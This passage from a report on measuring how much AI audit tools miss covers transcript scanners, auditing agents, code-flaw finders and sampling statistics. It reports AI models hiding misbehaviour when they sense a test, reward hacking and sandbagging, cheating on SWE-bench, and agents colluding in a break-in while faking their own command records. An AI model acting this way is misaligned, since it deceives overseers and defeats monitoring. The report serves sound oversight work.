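There is some evidence that the tools can find unexpected problems. Anthropic's third agent found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency in Claude 4 to drift into a state that the company called "spiritual bliss". An automated scan of 11,060 transcripts found the faulty user messages in AuditBench, which were also unplanned. Both findings are reassuring, but they don't show how much the tools missed. An easy improvement would be to have people who didn't help build the tool choose the behaviours to plant.

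The third objection, which has no counterpart in e-discovery, is that many capable models recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. If that happens during an audit, the transcripts won't contain the bad behaviour, so reviewers can't find it however carefully they read them.

For the second version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote the situations to be more believable and added a filter that made the auditor model redo anything implausible. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic had worked mainly from cases in which a model said outright that it suspected a test. It expects unspoken suspicion to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

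For most models, the rate of misbehaviour stayed about the same after these changes. This might mean that suspicion of a test had little effect on behaviour, or that the models still suspected one and didn't say so. Greater realism also meant that opportunities to misbehave came later in the conversation and among more routine material, and some models overlooked them. When a model misses the opportunity, a clean transcript is little evidence of its tendencies. For further realism, Petri's third version can run a test inside the same software that surrounds a model in real use.

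Planted behaviours can help measure this problem, but only if the altered model is about as good at spotting tests as the model under audit. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so success on altered copies of it is weak evidence about a much more capable model. Treutlein and colleagues came closer by altering a version of a recent Anthropic model. In one of their transcripts, a saboteur's written reasoning covered whether the situation was real or a test, and whether to behave well to gain trust. The auditor could catch it because the reasoning also included an explicit goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The team hasn't yet tested its audit on saboteurs that recognise a test but don't mention it.

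## Tools that search agent transcripts for rare misconduct

The transcripts of what a model's agents have done form a finite collection that people can read and label one by one, unlike the model's tendencies. That makes them the closest thing in AI auditing to the documents in a lawsuit, and the sampling methods used in e-discovery apply almost unchanged. The methods take more work with transcripts, though, because serious misconduct may be much rarer than responsive documents and transcripts can be very long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of transcripts in its tests, and its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages.

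### From a definition to a flag

A scanner is a program that searches transcripts for a pattern. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how to build one, using the example of agents that refuse to do cybersecurity tasks. The researchers began with a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. Blair and Maron's paralegals had the same problem with keyword searches in the 1980s.

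The team then defined four categories for a language-model scanner to apply: the agent tries the task in earnest, refuses at first but makes progress, avoids the task without saying so, or refuses throughout. The scanner reads the whole transcript, explains its reasoning, chooses a category and cites the messages it relied on. A person can then check those messages. The citations also reduce false alarms, since scanners sometimes report things that clearly aren't in the transcript.

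A reviewer can check a flag in a few minutes because it cites the relevant part of the transcript. An unflagged transcript has no citation, so the reviewer has to read all of it, which makes recall much more work to measure than precision.

Writing a good definition takes several attempts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a scanner to detect cheating in its own tests of AI agents. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it helped to start with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the official one. Staff then narrowed the rules to remove false alarms. This is the right order because staff can see and correct false alarms, but never see the cases the scanner misses.

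CAISI also ran several model reviewers on the same transcripts and clarified its rules wherever the reviewers disagreed. Looking for disagreements takes little effort and helps find hard cases, but it can't reveal misconduct that every reviewer overlooks.

### How well existing scanners have done

The most useful public test is probably METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found problem behaviour in 1,676, mainly reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

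Several AI models then scored the reviewed transcripts from 0 to 10. At a cut-off that flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best scanners caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

METR thought its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% in an evaluation. In a collection of a million transcripts, nearly all of them harmless, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms. A lab that can check only 2,000 flags has to set a much stricter cut-off, which will lower recall by an amount that can't be calculated from these two figures.

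The collection also has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. If the test used all of them, the 95% interval for the 87% recall runs from about 79% to 93%. METR found these examples through unusual scores, keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", and some automated classification. The test leaves out any reward hacking that all these methods missed, so recall on all cases that occurred may well be lower. Nearly all the sandbagging examples came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had instructed to sandbag, and METR warns that such examples are often obvious.

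The other 8,229 transcripts are presumed harmless, but an estimated 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be about 490 errors, more than twice the number of natural examples of all kinds in the dataset. METR sensibly left these transcripts out of its test.

Dubois and colleagues report a much better result for their refusal scanner, which they built in Inspect Scout, AISI's open-source program. On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, the scanner had an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. (The paper gives both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind the scanner.) But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so the score is weak evidence about subtler behaviour. The team also rewrote one definition after seeing the results and ran the scanner again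 on the same validation set, so the second run wasn't an independent test.

Their general advice is stricter than what they did in their own example. They want the validation set to include transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, and ideally labelers wouldn't see the scanner's answers. They don't say how large the set should be, but in their example they used 25% of the data. A fixed percentage is a poor rule for rare misconduct, because 25% of a million transcripts is far more than anyone can read, and 25% of a small collection may contain no misconduct.

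Many users will do less than this. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, part of the Inspect Scout documentation, suggests looking through some transcripts, picking good examples and recording the right answer for each. Inspect Scout then reports how often the scanner agrees with those answers. The documentation fairly calls this a "rough heuristic" for judging changes to a scanner's instructions. Hand-picked examples can show that a change has made the scanner worse, but they can't show what share of the misconduct in a whole collection the scanner finds.

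Government testers have mostly checked the transcripts that their tools flagged. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 programming problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. OpenAI's o3 looked up the later, corrected code for two of the problems. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, so precision should be high, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others.

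For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, researchers tested their scanner on cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much it missed. They present their cheating rates as minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If the scanner had a recall of 80% and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 17.6%. This correction depends on how well the known cases represent all cheating. People tend to know about the easier cases, so the estimated recall may be too high and the corrected rate too low.

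### Searching the records of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes two searches, one for the relevant transcripts and another for particular behaviour within them.

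OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To find out how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six of the 15. In a larger test of about 300 messages concerning the attack, it traced 25%. Allowing for some failures to match messages with their authors, the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

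This was a good recall test because the message board was a record independent of OpenAI's keywords. It also led to a better search, in which OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board's location. After tracing another 100 random messages, METR concluded that the agents in its enlarged collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts themselves covered a little over 90% of the activity because many had gaps.

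A sample of 100 messages can establish a minimum of 95%, with 95% confidence, only if at least 99 of them have a known author, so the figure is better read as an estimate than a guarantee. The test also can't count agents that communicated only through other channels, although METR thinks those channels carried a small minority of the messages.

The investigators then had to search about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They gave most of this work to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One search was for transcripts in which an agent had faked parts of its own record by making it show one command while a different one ran. The search found 96, or about 7%. But the investigators knew of several cases it had missed, including the agent that had started the message board, so they treat 96 as a minimum.

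Known misses prove that recall was below 100%, but not how far below. To measure recall, someone would have to check a random sample of the roughly 1,200 transcripts that the search passed over. If 5 of 100 sampled transcripts contained faked commands, for example, the search would have missed about 60 cases and its recall would be about 62%. But a million-token transcript is roughly 750,000 words, which takes a person about 50 hours to read. Sampling short passages would be more practical, as long as the misconduct is visible within a passage.

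A careful reader may also find nothing wrong in a transcript because the agent has altered it, a problem that lawyers rarely face. The faking METR found was small in scale and obvious, but METR acknowledges that more sophisticated faking would have been harder to detect.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a lab has 1,000,000 transcripts. Its tool flags 2,000, and staff confirm misconduct in 1,200 of them. Staff also read a random sample of 2,000 from the 998,000 unflagged transcripts and find no misconduct. The stratified formula from Broiler Chicken would give a recall of 100%, but the sample is also consistent with the tool having missed many cases.

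If a share p of the unflagged transcripts contains misconduct, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the lab reads n randomly chosen transcripts and finds no misconduct, it can say with 95% confidence that p is no more than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Here 3/2,000 is 0.15%, and 0.15% of 998,000 is about 1,500. The tool may therefore have missed up to about 1,500 cases, so its recall could be as low as 1,200 ÷ 2,700, or about 44%.

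The lab has to base the sample size on the recall it wants to show. For 90% recall, the 1,200 confirmed cases must be at least 90% of all cases, so the tool can have missed no more than 133. That is 0.0134% of the unflagged transcripts, which requires a sample of about 22,500 (3 ÷ 0.000134). The other rows below use the same calculation.

| Recall to show | Misses allowed | Clean readings needed |
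|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 70% | 514 | 5,800 |
| 80% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 133 | 22,500 |
| 95% | 63 | 47,400 |

At 20 minutes each, 22,500 transcripts would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of one person's working time.

Lawyers make the same mistake when they choose a standard sample size and then work out what it shows. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* describes a discard pile of 100,000 documents in which a sample of 383 contains five responsive ones. The review has probably missed between 400 and 3,000 responsive documents. If it found 30,000, its recall is at least 91%, but if it found only 4,000, its recall could be as low as 57%.

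The sample must also contain no missed cases, which is demanding even for a good tool. If the tool's true recall is 95%, it has missed 63 cases. A random sample of 22,500 transcripts would include at least one of them about three times in four, and the lab would then fail to show 90% recall. If the lab planned from the start to allow for one missed case, it would need to read about 35,500 transcripts.

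The original 2,000 readings still let the lab estimate an upper limit on how many of its transcripts contain misconduct. Confirmed misconduct makes up 0.12% of the collection and missed misconduct at most another 0.15%, so the total is no more than about 0.27%. That may be all the lab needs to know if the misconduct is minor, but 1,500 possible misses is a lot if the misconduct consists of agents disabling their own logging.

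### Ways to read fewer transcripts

Choosing which transcripts to read more cleverly can't by itself avoid this much reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid method that can rule out m misses in an unflagged pile of N transcripts must read on the order of N/m of them, even when there are no misses to find. This is true even if the method adapts as it goes and has labels for every flagged transcript. In the example, N/m is about 7,500, and the rule of three requires reading three times that many for 95% confidence. So a simple random sample is close to the best possible, unless the lab knows or assumes something about where the misses are.

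One assumption is that the tool's scores are informative. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts scored just below the cut-off and the other 978,000 scored close to zero. If those 978,000 contained no misconduct, the lab would need to read only 450 of the 20,000, and find no misconduct in them, to show 90% recall. Webber explains that dividing a collection this way improves an estimate when the groups differ in prevalence, and that more of the readings should go to groups where prevalence isn't close to 0% or 100%.

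But nearly all of this saving comes from the assumption. Without it, the lab would still have to read about 22,000 of the low scorers. There is also evidence against the assumption. In one of METR's transcripts, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster instead altered the clock that timed it, so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't attempted to cheat. METR also found that scanners seldom used the middle of the scale, so there may be few near misses to sample. It makes sense to read the highest-scoring unflagged transcripts first, because finding misses there takes less reading, but the lab should report the upper limit for the low scorers separately.

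A second tool can also find cases the first one missed. If it turns up another 300 confirmed cases among the unflagged transcripts, the first tool's recall can't be higher than 1,200 ÷ 1,500, or 80%. This bound assumes only that the labels are right. Because the two tools have found 1,500 cases together, the number of clean readings needed to show 90% recall for the pair falls to about 18,000. Capture-recapture, which estimates how many cases both tools missed, requires the much stronger assumption that the tools miss cases independently.

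Tools are more likely to miss different things if they use different evidence. AISI's first sign of agent misconduct in one test came from network traffic rather than a transcript scanner. In July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they then searched all 122 runs of the test with a scanner and expert readers. In 10 runs, they found agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have overlooked.

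The lab can also read in stages. It might plan two checks and allow a 2.5% chance of error at each. If the first 27,600 readings are all clean, the tool passes and the lab stops. Otherwise the lab continues to 41,700 readings and passes the tool if they contain no more than one case. This takes more readings than a single test when everything is clean, but a good tool can still pass if one case turns up. Reading in stages saves the most work when the tool is bad. If the tool had missed 1,500 cases, the first would turn up after about 670 readings on average, and the lab could stop long before 22,500 readings and go back to improving the tool.

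As with repeated tests in a lawsuit, the lab has to fix the plan in advance and leave the tool unchanged throughout. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show how a lab can test several cut-offs for the same tool, provided it lists them in advance, and then use the passing cut-off that creates the least work. This could be useful because a lower cut-off sends more transcripts to staff but misses less misconduct.

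The result applies only to the collection the lab sampled. Next month's transcripts may come from a new agent that misbehaves in new ways. Dubois and colleagues add that the scanner needs a new validation when the model behind it changes, so a lab that replaces its models every few weeks could spend much of its time revalidating.

### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that the person reading a transcript labels it correctly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state this assumption for their main results and relax it only when the lab knows the minimum share of misconduct that readers recognise. If readers recognise 80% of it, the upper limit on misses rises from 1,500 to about 1,900, and the minimum recall falls from 44% to 39%.

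False misses can do more damage, as they can in a large discard pile of documents. If a reader wrongly marked one clean transcript in 1,000 as misconduct, the 22,500 readings would produce about 22 false misses, and estimated recall would fall to 55% even if the tool had missed nothing. A blind second check of the apparent misses is therefore as necessary here as in a lawsuit. The lab can also mix in transcripts with known misconduct to see how many its readers catch, which seems especially worthwhile when someone may read thousands of clean transcripts in a row.

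Readers can disagree about a transcript without either being wrong. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its Hugging Face transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with their records, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. For such judgments, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several readers, measuring how often they agree, and combining their labels by majority vote or with a statistical model. A majority vote gives each transcript a single label, which hides close calls. It would be better to report recall under both a strict and a loose definition, so that others can see how much it depends on the definition.

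Part of the disagreement may come from the agents' instructions. In one hacking test, CAISI told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. After it rewrote rules like this one, its scanner raised fewer false alarms.

Having a model label the sample saves a lot of reading, and is reasonable if the model makes different mistakes from the tool. If it makes the same mistakes, the recall estimate can be far too high. Suppose the tool has found 1,200 cases and missed 2,000, so its true recall is 37.5%. A random sample of 22,500 unflagged transcripts would contain about 45 of the missed cases. If the model labelling the sample recognised 80% of them, the estimated recall would be about 43%. A model from the same family as the tool, which tends to miss the same kinds of case, might recognise only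 10%, giving an estimate of about 86%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the model would keep missing those cases.

Dubois and colleagues warn that model judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another instance of the model to review the case, it wrote that the write-up may have overstated the problem.

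METR saw no sign that the model was lying but couldn't rule it out. It was particularly concerned because agents running on the same model had just cooperated in the attack. Asking an agent about its own conduct is no more reliable. In AISI's tests, models said less than half the time that their attempted cheating was wrong.

A judge from a different company is a better choice but, like Petri's three judges, it still needs to be checked against human labels. A lab should have people label a set of transcripts without seeing the judge's answers, then measure how much of the misconduct the judge detects. The set needs to include cases the tool missed, because a judge that detects only what the tool found can't be used to estimate how much the tool misses.

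## Tools that search code for flaws

Transcripts show what an agent did, while the code around the agent determines what it can do and how much of its activity is recorded. An auditor searching an AI developer's code might look for a disabled log, a safety check that the program sometimes skips, or a source of training data that bypasses the filter for dangerous material. Code is a finite collection, like transcripts, but serious flaws in it can be extremely rare, and it is often unclear what counts as a single flaw.

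### What counts as one flaw

Suppose one file records each agent action only if a certain setting is on. A second file turns the setting on by default. A third file, which starts the agent on one group of machines, turns it off to save disk space. Each file looks reasonable on its own, but together they leave the agent's actions on those machines unrecorded. A tool that flags only the third file could arguably be credited with finding either the whole flaw or a third of it.

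Recall can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by flaw or by file. If a codebase has ten flaws, each spread over three files, and a tool flags one file for each of nine flaws, its recall is 90% counted by flaw and 30% counted by file. Counting by flaw seems better, where a flaw counts as found if the flag would lead a competent reader to the problem. The auditor should write that rule down before the test, because it could be applied too generously afterwards.

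In October 2026, the project behind PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on other people's servers. According to Pearlman's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines. Researchers had also reported several different attacks with the same underlying cause. An evaluator could therefore count two flaws, 200 files or a handful of attacks. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the security team groups reports by root cause. That makes sense for measuring recall too, since a tool shouldn't get credit more than once for finding the same mistake.

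### Seventy planted flaws

The best-known public test of these tools is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, describes the task as building fully autonomous systems to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects. DARPA staff say the organisers put 70 new flaws into 54 million lines of code for the final.

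| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found by at least one team | 22 | 54 |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The semifinal figures come from DARPA (2024). In the final, the teams together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost at about $152 per successful task and the average time to patch a flaw at 45 minutes.

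With 70 flaws, the 95% interval for the 77% recall is about 66% to 86%, if the planted flaws are a fair sample of the flaws that matter. This is much narrower than the interval 14 planted behaviours can give. But 77% is the combined recall of seven finalists. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, found 28 flaws and patched 19. Its recall was at most 40%, even if all 28 were planted, so users shouldn't expect a single system to find three-quarters of the flaws.

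The 18 real flaws give a rough check on whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. If the teams were equally good at finding both, 18 would be about 77% of the real flaws, and the code would have contained only about 23, which is implausibly few for 54 million lines. The real flaws were probably harder to find than the planted ones, in which case recall for them was well below 77%.

The competition is also weak evidence about the flaws an AI auditor would look for. Its scoring rewarded teams for proving that a flaw existed, which is fairly easy for many security flaws because the right input crashes the program. Switching off a log doesn't cause a crash, and a tool can't recognise it as a flaw without some indication that the log was supposed to be on. A lab could test whether a tool finds such flaws by planting them in a copy of its own code, for example by removing a safety check or adding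 an unfiltered data source.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged code would be a poor alternative. The finalists missed 16 planted flaws in 54 million lines, so a person would have to read about 3.4 million random lines, on average, to find one of them.

### Wrong labels and missing totals

Instead of planting flaws, testers can use a dataset of past ones, but then their results depend on its labels. A common shortcut is to label code as flawed if a later security fix changed it, and clean otherwise. That rule would label about 200 files as flawed because of the PHP fix, although many probably changed only to fit the new design. If 30 of 100 files labelled as flawed are harmless, a perfect tool will flag only the other 70 and score 70% recall, and a tool that has memorised the labels will score higher.

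The "clean" labels can also be wrong, because they often mean only that nobody has found a flaw yet. If DARPA had treated everything except its planted flaws as clean, the 18 real discoveries would have counted as false alarms. A tool that reported those 18 and the 54 planted flaws would then have had a precision of 75%, although every report was right.

Much of the newer evidence comes from searches of real software, where nobody knows the total number of flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard on the flaws that Claude has found in widely used open-source programs. Its "true positive rate" covers the candidates that outside security firms have reviewed, so it measures precision. The PHP security team has published 15 flaws since 1 July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. This helps in planning how many staff to hire, but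 neither set of figures indicates how many flaws remain.

### Estimating the total from two tools

Capture-recapture gives an estimate of the total without planted flaws. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals, and statisticians have also used it to estimate the number of hidden faults in software. Suppose one tool finds 40 flaws in a lab's code and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second tool has found half of the first tool's 40. If it finds half of all flaws, then its 30 must be half of 60:

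Estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the tools have found 50 different flaws (40 + 30 − 20), so their joint recall is 50 ÷ 60, or 83%. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total number of flaws anywhere from roughly 50 to 70, so joint recall could be as low as 71%.

A bigger problem is that the flaws the first tool found may be easier to find than the rest. The second tool found half of them, but it may have found less than half of all flaws. Suppose the code contains another 60 flaws that neither tool can detect, perhaps because each spans several files. The tools would still find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, so the results would look the same and the formula would still give 60. The true total would be 120, and joint recall would be 42% instead of 83%.

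Tools that specialise can cause the opposite error. If one tool mostly reads program code and the other mostly configuration files, they might find only five of the same flaws, and the formula would give 240. But tools built on similar models and trained on similar code seem much more likely to miss the same things.

The PHP flaws show how badly overlap can mislead. The security firm Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, 11 August 2026, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another attack on it two weeks later. If each team is counted as finding the same single problem, a naive capture-recapture estimate would be that no others remained. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November.

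The three teams weren't trying to list every flaw, so this isn't a fair test of the method. They also weren't very independent. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

### Chao's estimator in document review

With more than two searches, an estimator devised by the statistician Anne Chao can allow for some items being harder to find than others. It uses n, the number of different items found, f₁, the number that exactly one search found, and f₂, the number that exactly two found:

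Estimated total = n + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

There are probably many undiscovered items if most of the known ones have turned up in only one search, and few if most have turned up twice.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) applied this to document review. Five machine-learning programs, rather than several reviewers, took turns suggesting documents for one person to label. If a program suggested a document the person had already labelled, it received the existing label, so the person did not have to read the document again. The system kept a separate list of the relevant documents each program had found.

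One example is a medical-style literature review with 2,481 documents, of which 120 were relevant. After 500 labels, the system had found 92 of the relevant documents. Of these, 40 had been found by exactly one program and 33 by exactly two. The estimated total was 92 + 40² ÷ 66, or about 116, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145. This put recall at 79%, compared with a true figure of 77%. A version of the estimator that also uses the documents found by three or more programs gave a total of 125.

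Bron and colleagues propose stopping the review once the number found is close enough to the estimated total or, more cautiously, to the upper end of the estimate's interval. In their simulations, the rule performed well on several datasets.

When some documents are harder to find than others, Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the total, so the recall it implies is an upper bound. An auditor could reasonably take a recall estimate of 60% as a sign that the tools are missing a lot, but an estimate of 95% would be much less informative.

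The method also needs the searches to be independent, meaning that one program's finding a document doesn't make another more likely to find it. Bron and colleagues arranged this by using different algorithms and separate training sets. The method still can't count documents that all five programs would rank near the bottom, such as those with none of the usual vocabulary. An auditor who ran one model five times on a lab's code would get a less reliable estimate, because the runs would tend to find the same flaws and the formula would give a low estimate of how many were left.

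### Proof instead of sampling

All of these methods estimate how many flaws remain, whereas formal verification can show that there are none of a certain kind. Someone states a property, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", in mathematical language, and a person or an AI then writes a proof that a computer can check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because their mistakes in a proof do no harm. The checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

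Until recently, proving security properties of a single program took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved such properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, adds that the proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs, not just the source code that programmers wrote.

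Fuzzing, like an elusion test, can easily miss rare problems. A million inputs without a crash are weak evidence against a flaw that only one input in a billion triggers. Anthropic and Theorem turned the existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that the programs would exit normally on every permitted input, including those no fuzzer had tried.

No such proof exists for a program that can crash, so the attempt also exposed bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says Claude found hundreds of bugs in 123 libraries that had already been through fuzzing, and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. With so many bugs left after fuzzing, the figure of 23 real flaws in DARPA's 54 million lines also looks far too low.

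These bugs could be useful for measuring recall. Once a repaired program has passed, the bugs fixed along the way should be a nearly complete list of the ways the original could crash, within the limits of the proof. A tester could run an ordinary audit tool on the original code and score its findings against that list. The flaws would be natural and there would be few unknown misses, but the result would apply only to crashes.

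The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they are limited to 239 fuzz tests, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Code that those tests never reach isn't covered. A library could also pass and still give wrong answers, because the proofs rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks.

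Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify a proof in its field, and its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. For a full cryptographic protocol, someone may have to audit a thousand lines of statements and definitions.

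An AI lab might want to prove that no agent acts before the system has recorded the action. It would have to define "action" and "recorded" precisely, and the proof would have to cover the configuration files, since the flaw in the earlier example was in one. If the definition of "action" left out messages between agents, the proof would be valid but the log would still be incomplete. The effort seems worthwhile for a small, critical piece of code such as a logger, because no sample could give equal assurance. The proof would cover only the logger, so it couldn't show that the model behaves well or that staff read the logs.

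### What earlier audits of PHP missed

People sometimes learn what an audit missed when somebody else finds it later. The two PHP flaws affected every version released since 2012. In the more serious one, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to take over the server.

Calif's *php2shell* traces the warnings back to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier vulnerability involving the memory limit. In 2020 someone reported that long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, but the report attracted little attention. In 2024, five people from the French security firm Quarkslab spent 57 days on PHP's first external audit in years.

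Mihail Kirov, one of those auditors, says in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that his team found two problems in the same part of the code and could reliably make PHP crash. They suspected the problems were more serious, but they reported the crash as a way to knock a website offline, not as a way to take it over. Their tests used a common server setup that shuts the whole process down after such a crash, which hid the damage. On the other common setup, the process keeps running with the damaged data.

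Kirov later went back to the 2024 software and the original test. Turning that test into the serious version required changing three characters, adding 923 characters of filler and using the other server setup. The three-character change alone would have produced the same harmless-looking crash, and the team would have reported the same verdict with more confidence.

The audit flagged the right code but didn't recognise the danger, so whether it found the defect depends on which of the two is being scored. A dataset built from the 2024 report would have listed the wrong severity for two years, and a tool that rated the problem critical would have lost marks.

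Finding the problem didn't get it fixed, either. While repairing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer saw the first signs of the deeper flaw. The security team considered several fixes, but each had serious drawbacks, nobody had a working attack, and the work repeatedly stalled. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". A lab that measured only its tool's recall would count finding a flaw like this as a success, however long the fix took.

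Earlier in 2026 the Foundation also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. It credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear. Calif hadn't expected to find anything critical, because "everyone and every lab" had already searched PHP with AI, but it found the first signs of the attack within days by asking questions based on Esser's 2004 work. According to Constantin, the firm used only generally available models and thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model did. A recall figure for a code tool therefore depends a good deal on who uses it, as the figures for auditing agents did in AuditBench.

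Later discoveries put an upper limit on an earlier audit's recall, just as a second tool's findings do with transcripts. But only flaws that existed at the time of the audit count as misses, so the seven flaws that PHP patched in November don't automatically count against the 2024 audit. One of those patches corrected an incomplete fix to the October flaws.

This kind of evidence accumulates quickly for PHP because so many people search its code for flaws. Hardly anyone outside an AI lab can search the lab's private code, so two years without a new discovery would mean much less for that code. The lab could keep a copy of the code as it stood at each audit and have a different team search it again a year later with newer tools. If the team found a serious flaw that the original audit missed, the lab could check whether its current tool still misses it.

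## A validation protocol for AI audits under present rules

A lab that checked its audit tools this carefully would go well beyond its current obligations. Governments have begun asking AI companies for outside audits, but none of the main rules seems to require anyone to measure how much an audit tool misses.

### What the rules require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks that those controls detect what they should, an external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

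According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Testing whether detection works requires estimating what it misses, so the accord arguably implies a recall test. But its reported terms don't mention one, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these matters undefined.

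California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. Neither law limits how much an audit tool may miss. Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* that, by August 2026, state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors.

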